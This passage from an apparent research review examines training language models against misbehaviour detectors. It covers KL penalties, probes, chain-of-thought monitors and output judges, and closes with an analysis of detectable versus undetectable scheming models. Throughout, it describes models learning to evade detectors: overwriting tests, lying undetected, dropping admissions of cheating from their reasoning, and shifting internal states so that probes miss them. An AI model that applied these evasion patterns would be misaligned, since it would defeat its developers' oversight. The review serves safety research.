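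The difference arises because one set of weights handles all the problems. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on the others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer stopped mattering. This suggests that a detector blind spot that covers nearly every task is more dangerous than many narrow ones with the same overall miss rate.

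Even without a KL penalty, a strategy's initial probability affects whether training selects it. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without the penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. This favours honesty if the model is initially much more likely to pass honestly than to cheat undetected. If it can't pass honestly, training favours whichever undetected cheat was most probable at the start.

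### Strong and weak KL penalties in practice

Cundy and Gleave tested how β, the weight on the KL penalty, affected their lie-detector training. Their reference model, a version of Llama fine-tuned on the labellers' preferred answers, rarely lied. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, training with a β below 0.05 produced policies that told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers. The share of lies fell towards zero as β increased. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, β made much less difference. They conclude that the KL penalty, which developers often see as a way to avoid garbled output, helped keep their policies honest.

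The change happens at values of β similar to those in the worked example, where the reward gap is also 1 point. This is weak support for the formula at best, because the million was not chosen to match Cundy and Gleave's model, and GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group, so a 1-point gap in reward isn't a 1-point gap in the training signal. Cundy and Gleave also calculate the KL penalty over the whole response, while other implementations calculate it for each word fragment. A β of 0.1 in one paper may therefore be much stricter or looser than in another.

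A β of 0.1 isn't clearly safe even in the paper's own experiments. It was the default in the main comparison, where policies mostly lied if the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. With a β of 0.001, the answers all followed one vague template, which a developer reading a few of them would notice, but at the default they were varied and fluent.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with an LLM judge that didn't reason before scoring, and checked the results with a stronger judge. The policies exploited the first judge to a similar degree with no KL penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Differences in scale might explain this, or the exploits might not have been rare to begin with. If a reference model produces evasive responses a fifth of the time, honest ones are only four times as common,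 and keeping evasive responses in the minority when they earn 1 more point of reward would require a KL weight (β) above 0.72.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the protection from a KL penalty becomes unreliable as agents grow more advanced. They consider a reference model that predicts what a trusted person would do. Because the model is uncertain about that person, it may give some probability to things the person would never do, and the KL penalty for doing them is then small. They say that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found some evidence that the argument is relevant in practice.

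Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when a reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme overestimates aren't vanishingly rare. Some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the KL penalty works better. A detector whose penalty has a fixed maximum can't produce unlimited errors, so the result is more worrying for learned reward models than for detectors.

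### Whether developers can afford a strong penalty

Cundy and Gleave doubt that a KL penalty as strong as theirs is practical for frontier models, because developers use ever lower values of β when they train models to reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several papers that argue for dropping the penalty altogether because models naturally move away from the reference model as they learn long chains of thought. Wong and colleagues used a β of 0.001. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a penalty this small would do almost nothing against a 3-point reward gap, since honest work would have to start out e^3000 times as common as evasion.

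The trend isn't universal, and *Scaling Up RL* itself keeps the penalty for stability. It says that arguments for removing the penalty often concern models without any supervised fine-tuning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trains a trillion-parameter model of that kind and still includes a KL penalty in the first stage. In both papers, the penalty is meant to keep training stable and productive, so a β that achieves this may not be high enough to prevent evasion.

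*Scaling Up RL* also reports that the penalty can come to dominate training, until the policy hardly changes. Its remedy is to reset the reference model from time to time, replacing it with a recent copy of the policy. This lets the model keep improving, but the formula suggests it also weakens the protection. If training reaches its optimum, and the developer then makes that policy the new reference and trains to the optimum again, the result is

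π_ref(y) × exp(2r(y)/β) / Z

If the reference model is reset to the trained model between rounds, two rounds at a β of 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.05, with a new constant Z. In the worked example, a single reset would raise evasion from 2% to 99.8%.

Real training may not behave this way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that resets lead to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward, and that the reward is more accurate there. The paper also proposes steering training towards flat regions directly by penalising large gradients. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and prevented a model from exploiting an LLM judge on maths problems. The judge supplied the reward, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a separate detector.

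A developer can also change what the KL penalty protects. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, use the penalty to preserve a model's reference persona, roughly its usual way of behaving, so that habits learned under one system prompt don't spread to others. In their reinforcement learning experiments, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they evaluated, without losing the accuracy gained from training.

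### Giving the policy fewer chances to explore

The choice of algorithm made an even bigger difference than β in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Their GRPO policies switched abruptly to lying, but policies trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates, and lied gradually more as the detector got worse. The value of β hardly mattered in DPO. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, fewer than 10% of answers were deceptive even when β was very low.

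Both methods started from the same prompts and labelled answers. Under GRPO, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them all, which gives the policy direct feedback about which wordings of a lie score highest. DPO trains on only two prepared answers per prompt, so it provides little evidence about which features let a lie escape the detector.

DPO seems to have learned roughly how often the labellers preferred lies, but not which lies the detector would miss. By Cundy and Gleave's figures, the labellers choose the lie 5% of the time if the detector catches every lie and 73% of the time if it catches none. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, a policy that matched the labellers' rate would lie about 17% of the time. The DPO policy trained with that detector lied on 15 of 100 prompts. If labellers choose detected lies 12% of the time, as the researchers'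 formula implies, the expected rate is 23%, and the policy lied a little less often than the labellers chose lies.

DPO's result is less impressive than the comparison with GRPO suggests, because the policy's honesty depended on labels that mostly favoured the truth. If the detector had missed most lies, DPO would have produced a dishonest policy. DPO also tends to perform worse than algorithms that learn from the model's own responses. A model needs exploration to discover better ways of solving problems, but exploration also gives it chances to get better at cheating.

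Shorter training also limits exploration, because the model may never sample a rare form of evasion. The model can therefore stay honest in a short run even with a β at which the optimal policy would mostly evade the detector, unless training first rewards partly evasive responses and so makes full evasion more likely.

### Direct and indirect pressure

A developer could add a probe's score to the loss, the quantity that gradient descent reduces. The gradient would then pass through the probe and show how to change each weight so that the same text gets a lower score. This would put direct pressure on the model to hide what the probe reads.

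GRPO and other policy-gradient methods don't do this when the detector only affects the reward. Each sampled response y changes the weights in proportion to

advantage(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The second factor is the direction that makes y more likely, and it doesn't depend on the detector. The detector changes only the advantage, a single number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. The update therefore contains no information about how to produce the same text with different internal states.

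Indirect pressure can easily produce semantic evasion, because cheats that the detector already misses get a higher advantage than cheats it catches. It is harder to predict whether indirect pressure also produces representation evasion. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) found that internal states shifted during ordinary reinforcement learning, and that adding a probe penalty didn't make the shift larger.

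Wong and colleagues disagree, because internal states did shift in all their probe-penalty runs, after semantic evasion had made cheating common. They measure the shift with a drift score, which is the probe's score on the trained model's internal states minus its score on the original model's. A more negative score means more evasion.

Two details suggest that the penalty itself caused the drift. Wong and colleagues trained probes at five of the model's 36 layers but used only the layer 22 probe for the penalty. The drift was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. If the drift were a general effect of learning to cheat, it would probably not centre on the one layer that affected the reward. The policy also learned to cheat in some runs that used the same kind of probe for screening instead of a penalty, and they saw no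 drift in those runs.

The point about gradients still holds, since the update doesn't directly optimize against the probe. But reinforcing a response also strengthens the computations that led to it. If low-scoring responses tend to come from states in which the probed feature is weak, reinforcing them might weaken that feature more generally. The experiments don't test this possible explanation, but they do show that a developer can't rule out representation evasion just by keeping the probe out of the loss function. Stopping a run as soon as cheating becomes common might prevent this evasion, because the internal states changed after that point.

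### How much of the reward the detector controls

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the detector influenced the reward. They compared a penalty proportional to the detector's score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and screening. They set the penalty weight at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the 3-point reward for passing, and tried stricter and more lenient thresholds.

To compare these set-ups, they calculated what they call monitor reward dominance:

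average of |penalty| / (reward for compiling + reward for passing)

They averaged dominance over the first 20 steps, before cheating had emerged. Set-ups with higher dominance had less cheating (a correlation of −0.65). This fits the failure of light penalties here and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

Higher dominance also went with more representation evasion. Its correlation with the drift score was −0.24, so the probe's scores tended to fall further when the detector controlled more of the reward. This weaker correlation may understate the direct effect, because a strong penalty can encourage drift but can also prevent the cheating that usually comes before it, and the two effects partly cancel out.

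Because the researchers measured dominance before cheating emerged, it mostly reflects false alarms. At the start, the model solves about 20% of the problems, so its average reward is about 1.1 points. The middle-threshold probe wrongly flags 9.6% of honest responses and deducts 3 points each time. That averages 0.29 points per honest response, which divided by the average reward gives a dominance of roughly 0.26. The lenient threshold gives a dominance of about 1.1, meaning penalties on honest work are about as large as the reward. A perfect detector with the same 3-point penalty would have a dominance of zero until the first cheat appeared.

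False alarms can teach a policy about the detector even if the policy never cheats. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are honest failures and the detector wrongly flags two of them. The flagged attempts get an advantage of about −2.65 and the other 14 get about +0.38. All 16 did equally badly at the task, so the update teaches the policy only what the detector flags. Screening would remove the two flagged attempts and leave 14 with identical rewards, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

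Training against a probe can make it worse at detecting cheating, as happened in the honest run where the lenient probe's flags faded away. Because that run contained no cheats, Wong and colleagues tested the probe on cheating responses from other models. It caught 89% of them before the run and only 48% afterwards. The developer would have got the behaviour they wanted but lost much of their ability to check for cheating later, and nothing in the outputs would have revealed the loss.

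At the strongest setting, a proportional penalty at twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs collapsed. The average penalty was initially close to the full reward for a correct solution, so training had little to do with programming. The runs that collapsed while training against a probe had an average drift score of −0.62, compared with −0.24 in the ordinary probe-penalty runs.

An inaccurate probe therefore makes the penalty hard to set. A small penalty leaves cheating worthwhile, but one large enough to deter cheating can make avoiding the probe a goal in its own right. This problem should be milder for a detector with few false alarms, because honest responses then lose little reward even under a large penalty. A low false-positive rate isn't enough to prevent evasion, though. The policy learned to get past the LLM judge even though the judge flagged only 3.5% of honest responses and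 dominance never rose above 0.15 in those runs.

Screening avoids the pressure on internal states but gives up deterrence. Semantic evasion still occurred, and screening brought no benefit with LLM judges. Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every response that met their definition of cheating, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. A response that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem didn't meet that definition, so it stayed in training and was rewarded, and overwriting tests became more common.

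They recommend combining screening with a lenient probe, which also removes many of these near-cheats. False alarms do less harm with screening than with a penalty because a wrongly flagged response is dropped instead of punished, though each one leaves less data to learn from. The improvement in medical chat came partly from this combination, but in the biography task, where the probe was weak, screening made the results slightly worse.

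## Whether it matters what the detector reads

A developer also has to choose what the detector reads. Wong and colleagues' judge read finished code, Baker and colleagues' detector read the chain of thought, and Jiang and colleagues' probes read internal states. Mowshowitz's ban allows penalties on finished code but not on the chain of thought or internal states. One way to test this distinction is to suppose that the policy evades the penalty and ask what the developer could still check.

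| Penalty on | Successful evasion | What the developer can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A cheat that the output detector accepts | Reasoning, internal states, and the same outputs with better tests |
| Reasoning | A cheat with innocent-looking reasoning | Outputs and internal states |
| Internal states | A cheat that the probe scores as honest | Outputs, reasoning, and the same internal states with a new probe |

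By this measure, a penalty on reasoning does the most harm, because a second monitor would read the same uninformative text. How useful the remaining evidence is depends on the misbehaviour. If a program overwrites its own tests, anyone who reads the code can find the cheat, so losing the reasoning is an inconvenience. If a model deliberately underperforms, its outputs may look like honest failures, and its reasoning may be the only practical place to detect it.

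*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* arranges detectors by timescale. A probe reads part of a single computation step, a reasoning monitor reads a whole train of thought, and an output judge reads the result. A developer could also look at how an agent's work turned out over months of real use. The post suggests that a developer who trains against detectors at the shorter timescales may still be able to evaluate with the longer ones.

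### When a penalty on reasoning conflicts with the reward

Some experiments have found that training on the chain of thought ruins it as evidence, and others have found that it stays readable. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, offer a way to predict which will happen before training starts. They split the reward in two:

total reward = output reward + CoT reward

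The output reward depends only on the final output, such as whether the code passes its tests, and the chain-of-thought (CoT) reward only on the reasoning text, such as whether a monitor flags it. They argue that the output reward shapes the computation a model needs to reach its answer, while the CoT reward shapes only the words it writes while reasoning. The key question is whether a model can satisfy both rewards and still describe truthfully what it is doing.

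| Relation between the two rewards | Definition | Example of a CoT reward | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well forces the model into computations that also raise the output reward | Rewarding sound steps in a derivation and penalising flawed ones | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation accurately | Rewarding reasoning written entirely in capitals | None |
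| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the computation the output reward calls for | Penalising talk of cheating while the grader still pays for cheating | Falls |

A model required to write in capitals can still say that it is about to hack the tests, so the rule doesn't remove any information the monitor needs.

In the last case, the grader rewards passing the tests, even by cheating. The monitor reduces the reward when the reasoning discusses the cheat, but it can't penalise the cheat itself, so the model gets the most reward by cheating and writing about something else in its reasoning.

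The cost inequality gives the same answer. For a cheat with clean reasoning, the detection rate t′ is zero, so honest work earns more only if

c > (1 − s)R + λf

where c is what the model loses by cheating without reasoning about it in writing. No penalty weight can help, since a larger λ only raises the right-hand side. For a simple cheat c is close to zero. It could be large for a cheat that takes long planning, if the model can't plan that far without writing the plan down.

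Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks. In one, the model inserted backdoors into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about them. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They used ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model adapts to feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Monitorability collapsed under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others. This is stronger evidence that in-conflict rewards reduce monitorability than that aligned rewards improve it, because monitorability under aligned rewards stayed high but wasn't shown to increase.

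In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a plain length penalty. The model started using abbreviations so terse that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. So a developer can create a conflict without any misbehaviour detector, just by trying to save tokens.

In-conflict rewards were also much harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong initial tendency for language models to write down the important steps of their reasoning, which takes a lot of training pressure to overcome. They think this explains why some earlier experiments rewarded obfuscation but didn't produce it. It also means that a short experiment with no obfuscation is weak evidence about what a long training run would produce.

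The framework assumes that the model's reasoning is transparent to begin with and that the model works through the important steps there. Most real training sets also don't fit it neatly, because the same penalty on talk of cheating can conflict with the output reward on some problems and not on others. There is no conflict when the model can solve a problem honestly, since it can earn the full output reward while truthfully describing its work, but when it can't, only cheating earns that reward. The share of problems with a conflict therefore depends on the solve rate.

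### Letting the monitor see more

The best-known obfuscation result comes from a pure case of conflict. Baker and colleagues let the monitor read the agent's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy objects that this made obfuscation the easiest option, because the model only had to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and didn't have to disguise the hack itself. A monitor that saw everything would have penalised the hack too, and solving the problem honestly might then have been easier than disguising both the hack and the intentions behind it.

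The same post describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors into code while evading monitors. When only an output monitor supplied the penalty, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated backdoors. When the penalty came only from a reasoning monitor, the model used its reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. That monitor could still be persuaded, even though it saw the output as well as the reasoning. With both monitors in the reward, the model couldn't use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor.

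Levy's objection therefore looks half right. Letting the monitor see more removes the conflict, but the model's arguments can then mislead it. A second monitor that sees only the code compensates for this. The experiment was a harsh test in one respect, because Anthropic rewarded the backdoor and the model had no honest way to score well.

OpenAI drew a more cautious lesson from its own results. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers accept a "monitorability tax" by forgoing whatever they would gain from strong direct pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company put no direct pressure on the reasoning of those two open-weight models. One drawback, according to the card, is that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so developers shouldn't show it to users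 unfiltered.

The framework suggests that this is stricter than necessary, since it treats all pressure on reasoning alike. Rewarding a model for reasoning that people can follow is probably close to orthogonal for most tasks, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests, while penalising evidence of reward hacking is in conflict. The post also raises little concern about training a model to imitate reasoning that cites safety rules, because the reasoning and the answer are supposed to follow the same rules. These arguments are vague, as the post acknowledges, but a developer could test a legibility reward fairly cheaply.

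### How a penalty on outputs changes the reasoning

A reward applied only to a model's outputs can still affect its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt showed this for a wrong reward on outputs. Drori and colleagues' *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* covers penalties on outputs, and an earlier research note on the same effect, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, describes the experiments in some detail. The researchers call the effect feedback spillover.

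The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on text puzzles with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector, worked out whether a new object would, and answered with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the explanation, but the word also became rare in the model's reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared from the reasoning entirely.

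The second task was closer to reward hacking. The model had to submit an answer to a checking program stored in a file it could open. The researchers had shifted the stored answer by a random amount, so no honest solution could pass. The model could pass only by reading the answer from the file or changing the program. In some runs they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, and in others a language model judged whether the output mentioned reading the file. The judge did not see the model's reasoning or the commands it ran.

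With the judge's penalty, the model mentioned reading the file less and less, both in its outputs and in its reasoning. Early in training, it openly stated in its reasoning that the program contained the answer. Later, it worked through the puzzle again as though it had never looked. In most responses, it claimed in its output that it couldn't read the file, in the same turn in which it read it. The pass rate was 82.6%, against 93.8% without the penalty, and nearly every pass came from cheating. A run four times as long reached 87%, and by then the judge flagged almost nothing in the reasoning either.

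The researchers propose two mechanisms. The first is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training the model to avoid a subject in one makes it avoid the subject in the other. The second would operate even if the weights were separate. The model's reasoning influences the output that follows, so safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns more reward, training reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

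The researchers tried to block the first mechanism with a simplified version of a proposal by Kokotajlo, which uses one model (the "mind") to write the reasoning and another (the "face") to write the output. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. The researchers take the partial failure as a sign that the second mechanism was also at work. Splitting the models at most doubles the computation, and their unoptimised runs on the second task took 30% longer.

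The note leaves remedies for the second mechanism to future work, but in a comment one of its authors suggests changing what each part of the response learns from. Ordinary training multiplies the whole response by the whole reward:

(task + penalty) × [∇ log π(reasoning) + ∇ log π(output | reasoning)]

The altered update leaves the penalty out of the first part:

task × ∇ log π(reasoning) + (task + penalty) × ∇ log π(output | reasoning)

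Here "task" is the reward for solving the puzzle and "penalty" is a negative number. The reasoning then gets credit only for helping with the task. This alone wouldn't stop the first mechanism, because the output's update still changes shared weights. The author therefore suggests combining it with separate models. The comment reports no test of the idea.

The word penalties are weak evidence by themselves, since a small model may just stop using a word everywhere. The judge's penalty is better evidence, but the model could read the stored answer without mentioning it, so it didn't have to write out that part of its thinking. A commenter on the note distinguishes this from encoded reasoning, where a model has to think in writing and disguises its thoughts. These experiments show no sign of encoded reasoning, and the researchers expect it would be hard to produce.

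In the second task, the penalty applied only to talk about the cheat, not to the cheat itself. This is the conflict case again, but in the output instead of the reasoning. A penalty like Wong and colleagues', which lowers the reward for code that overwrites the tests, should spill over into the reasoning differently. It favours whatever reasoning tends to come before unflagged code, including honest reasoning as well as concealment. A developer who penalises outputs would do better to penalise cheating than admissions of cheating.

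Spillover is a problem for Kaufmann and colleagues' framework, which sorts rewards by the text they are computed from. A penalty on the output's wording has no CoT term, so a developer applying the framework literally would find nothing to classify, even though the penalty would still change the reasoning.

### Probes compared with reasoning monitors

If output penalties affect the reasoning and reasoning penalties ruin it, penalties on internal states seem less strange. Some alignment researchers now argue that a probe is a safer training signal than a reasoning monitor, for two reasons. First, a developer can hold back probes that read other layers or were fitted to other data, and can fit new ones after the model is trained. Holding back a reasoning monitor doesn't give the same protection, because every monitor reads the same chain of thought. Second, people can read chains of thought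 but not internal states, so a probe penalty doesn't damage anything that human auditors were using.

Prasad and colleagues' hallucination experiment gives this some support. During training, their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Afterwards, the researchers ran the same probes on the trained model's internal states and used them to pick the best of 32 attempts at fixing each hallucination. The success rates were nearly the same whichever model's states the probes read, though this check used a single training run. A separate hallucination probe, which was never used for the reward, still caught 56–61% of hallucinations in the trained model, and 85–88% of its flags were correct.

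The researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but add that further optimisation might change this. The result is good evidence for probes that read a frozen copy, but weaker evidence for probes that read the model being trained, where Wong and colleagues saw the states shift.

One objection to the case for probes is that a reserve of them may be less varied than it looks. Two probes trained on the same labelled examples, even at different layers, can misjudge the same kind of cheat, and a policy that drifts towards that kind of cheat will evade both. Fitting a new probe helps only if someone has labelled examples of what the trained model now does. To get those examples, the developer has to find the cheats some other way, even though the probe was meant to find them.

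*The Obfuscation Atlas* shows how much a probe's training examples matter. It trained models on a coding task where hard-coding the expected answer received the most reward. Before this training, general deception probes, which were trained on examples from outside the task, separated cheating from honest work almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.99. Afterwards, general probes scored between 0.38 and 0.66, even when they were fitted to the trained model. A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding scored 1.00. A probe could therefore still easily detect the cheating, but building it required knowing what kind of cheating to look for.

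The other reply is that a probe penalty also changes the text. It favours responses, including their reasoning, that the probe scores as honest, so it can push the chain of thought towards innocent-sounding phrasing even if no monitor reads it. Most of the evasive responses in *The Obfuscation Atlas* weren't subtle. Some presented the cheat as good engineering, and some admitted to it outright after the graded code. A person reading the reasoning would spot most of this today, but developers shouldn't count on that continuing.

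Even with these replies, probes still seem better, at least for now and where a cheat would leave traces in the output. A narrow penalty on talk of cheating has the weakest case of any option discussed here, because it directly rewards concealment and ruins the evidence people use most. A penalty on outputs that targets the cheating itself is easier to defend, provided the developer doesn't assume it has left the model's reasoning unchanged.

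### Frozen and retrained probes

Much of the case for probes depends on being able to fit a new one after training, which is why Nanda worries more about refitting a probe during training than about keeping it frozen. A small shift in the model's internal states is enough to evade a frozen probe, and after that nothing pushes the states further. If the probe is refitted regularly, each evasion lasts only until the next refit, so training keeps pushing the states until they are hard for any probe of that type to read.

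*The Obfuscation Atlas* offers a little evidence on the other half of Nanda's view, that refitting would make the penalty work better. Periodic refitting made no substantial difference to how often its policies ended up honest. If that holds elsewhere, a developer who refits would be taking on the risk he describes for little benefit. This result doesn't show whether the risk is real. Testing that would require comparing how well new probes work after training with and without refitting.

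One commenter on Nanda's post guessed that reinforcement learning would do more damage than sending gradients through the probe, because gradients would defeat only that probe, while a policy that learns by trial and error might learn to think in ways that no probe detects. Nanda was less worried about a probe that only affects the reward. As evidence against his own guess, the commenter noted that a reward model trained on human preferences usually ends in a simple linear readout of a network's last layer, which makes it more or less a probe, and that years of training against such models don't seem to have wrecked interpretability. But reward models are normally separate networks that read the policy's text, so they resemble Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy more than a probe on the policy itself.

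### Separating what the probe reads from what the reward changes

A frozen copy protects the states that the probe reads because training can't change them. Byrnes wants similar protection inside a single system that keeps learning. For ordinary language models, he sees hope only if interpretability tools some day become good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. His defence covers only designs in which the reward changes a system's desires but not its beliefs.

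His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. Some innate mechanism must therefore respond to what a person believes, which makes it a kind of interpretability tool connected to the brain's reward. If that reward could change beliefs directly, the easiest way to feel better would be to stop believing that the friend is suffering. Because prediction errors train the beliefs instead, the unpleasant belief remains, and the person has a reason to help.

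Byrnes first wrote that such a system creates no gradient that undermines its own interpretability tool. On 13 February 2026 he added a footnote calling this oversimplified. The system may already have two deceptive plans available, one that the probe detects and one that it misses. The reward can't build the second plan from nothing, but will make it more common if the system happens to try it. A plan that triggers the probe less strongly could also earn slightly more than the first plan and lead to one that triggers it even less. This is semantic evasion. The separation protects against shifts in what the probe reads, but training can still favour plans that the probe already misses.

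One commenter suggested getting this separation in a language model with gradient routing, which restricts chosen updates to chosen parts of a network. Rewards from interpretability tools would then update only the parameters responsible for desires, though the commenter added that such parameters may not exist.

Byrnes doesn't think the arrangement is fully reliable in people either. He argues that someone who finds an innate social reaction overwhelming can learn to direct their attention so that it rarely fires, even though they still understand that the other person is angry and the reaction is supposed to respond to that belief.

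## Whether a clean record means good motives

Scheming means pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend while hiding those goals from them. A model that never triggers a scheming detector may be aligned, or it may scheme in ways that the detector misses. How reassuring a clean record is depends on whether aligned or scheming models more often end up with one, and training against the detector can change that.

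Whether a clean record means good motives depends on how many of the models that a training process might have produced would be aligned. The coding experiments can't settle this because they counted cheats among one model's responses.

### Three kinds of model

Mary Phuong's *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* (2026) sorts these possible models into three groups. Aligned models behave as their developers want and don't deceive them. Weak schemers are misaligned, and the detector catches them at least some of the time. Strong schemers are misaligned and evade the detector. "Detectable" and "undetectable" are clearer names, since a strong schemer needn't be stronger in any other way.

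In Phuong's worked example, a developer has several versions of a model, such as rejected release candidates, all trained in roughly the same way. The developer runs each version on a batch of situations from real use, and the detector finds scheming thoughts in 60% of the versions. The developer can't tell from the data how many of the other 40% are aligned and how many are scheming undetectably, so they have to assume a split. Phuong supposes that models at this level of capability have less than a 10% chance of scheming undetectably, which leaves at least 30% aligned.

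If training only removes the detectable schemers, 30 aligned models and 10 undetectable schemers remain out of every 100. The chance of getting an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, but the chance of getting an undetectable schemer also rises, from 10% to 25%. Phuong concludes that, in this case, a developer worried about existential risk should almost never train against a scheming detector.

Training might also generalise. Penalising the scheming that a detector catches could teach honesty more broadly, which would favour aligned models over undetectable schemers. Phuong measures this with a factor R (not the reward for passing a test, which often has the same letter):

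R = (aligned / undetectable, after training) / (aligned / undetectable, without training)

Write A, D and U for the initial probabilities of aligned models, detectable schemers and undetectable schemers. After training, the probability of an undetectable schemer is

U / (RA + U)

This is no higher than U if RA + U is at least 1. Since A + D + U = 1, that means RA ≥ A + D, or

R ≥ 1 + D/A

In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. At R = 3, the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers rises from 3:1 to 9:1, which brings undetectable scheming back to 10%. Phuong sees little evidence that training would generalise that well, so in this case she would abstain.

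The condition is stricter than it may seem. Suppose training turns every detectable schemer into either an aligned model or an undetectable schemer, and leaves the models already in those two groups unchanged. The table shows what happens to 100 models from the example.

| Detectable schemers that become aligned (of 60) | Aligned afterwards | Undetectable afterwards | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 10 | 3 |
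| 45 | 75 | 25 | 1 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 0.14 |

To reach R = 3, training has to align every detectable schemer or, for each one it fails to align, align another that the detector would never have flagged. Even R = 1, which Phuong describes as no generalisation, means that three quarters of the detectable schemers become aligned. The experiments on cheating give little reason to assume this will happen, because penalties there sometimes produced almost nothing but evasion.

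### Why more detections can call for more caution

The required R depends on D/A, so it rises as the detector flags more versions of the model. The next table keeps undetectable schemers fixed at 10%.

| Detectable | Aligned | Undetectable after plain removal | R needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 60% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 25% | 3 |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 9 |

Phuong accepts that more examples of bad behaviour give the model a fuller picture of what the developer wants it to avoid, but the same examples also show in more detail which failures are detectable. She thinks it matters a great deal where the examples come from. A thousand flagged transcripts from one version of the model may well help to align it. If the flags come from many separately trained versions, scheming is a common result of the training process, and some of those versions would probably become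 undetectable schemers under pressure.

Her condition counts only undetectable schemers, as if leaving a detectable one in place cost nothing. That is reasonable if the developer will catch it in time or never deploy it, but not in general. Let h be the expected harm from a detectable schemer, as a fraction of the harm from an undetectable one. Expected harm is proportional to U + hD before plain removal and to U/(A + U) afterwards, so removal reduces it when

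h > U / (A + U)

In the example, this is 25%. If monitoring and restrictions make a detectable schemer less than a quarter as dangerous as an undetectable one, the developer is better off leaving it alone and continuing to monitor it.

Phuong's exceptions fit this fairly well. If a developer is about to hand everything over to the AI, even a detectable schemer could be catastrophic, so h is close to 1 and it makes sense to remove as many schemers as possible. A developer might also accept more undetectable schemers if its safeguards would contain them and it mainly wants fewer attacks.

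There are also reasons not to train against the detector when R is high enough. Developers can use known schemers to demonstrate the risk to other companies and governments, and the frequency of known schemers may help researchers estimate how often future models will scheme undetectably. Phuong rejects another reason, keeping the detector to block harmful actions, because if training makes undetectable schemers less likely, the detector would only block schemers that training could have removed.

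### Whether the assumptions hold

One commenter on Phuong's post described a way to remove detectable schemers without changing the balance among the rest. If the developer restarts training whenever the detector finds scheming, and each attempt is independent of the last, the results match the formula for plain removal. A penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it may merely adjust a scheming model until the detector no longer flags it.

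The line between detectable and undetectable is also blurry. By Phuong's definition, a model that triggers the detector in one situation out of 1,000 is a detectable schemer. A developer who checks 100 situations has about a 10% chance of seeing a flag, while one who checks 5,000 has a 99% chance. The same commenter said that the line probably depends on effort, clues and luck, and that researchers would have to work on cases near it and gradually learn to detect harder ones. They can't study an undetectable schemer, because they could never confirm that they had one.

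Another commenter suspected that a model first schemes in ways the detector catches, then learns from the penalty to scheme undetected. If so, U would be close to zero before training, and R far below 1. The commenter preferred a plan from the AI 2027 forecast, in which developers try different training environments on a misaligned but controlled model and read its reasoning to see which of the intended goals it adopted. No version of the model would find out why the developers had withdrawn another.

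Measuring R on model organisms, which are models made misaligned on purpose, could give a falsely high value, because their misalignment can be shallow and real scheming may be harder to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that simple probes can catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears, and that ordinary further training can make small ones forget the trigger.

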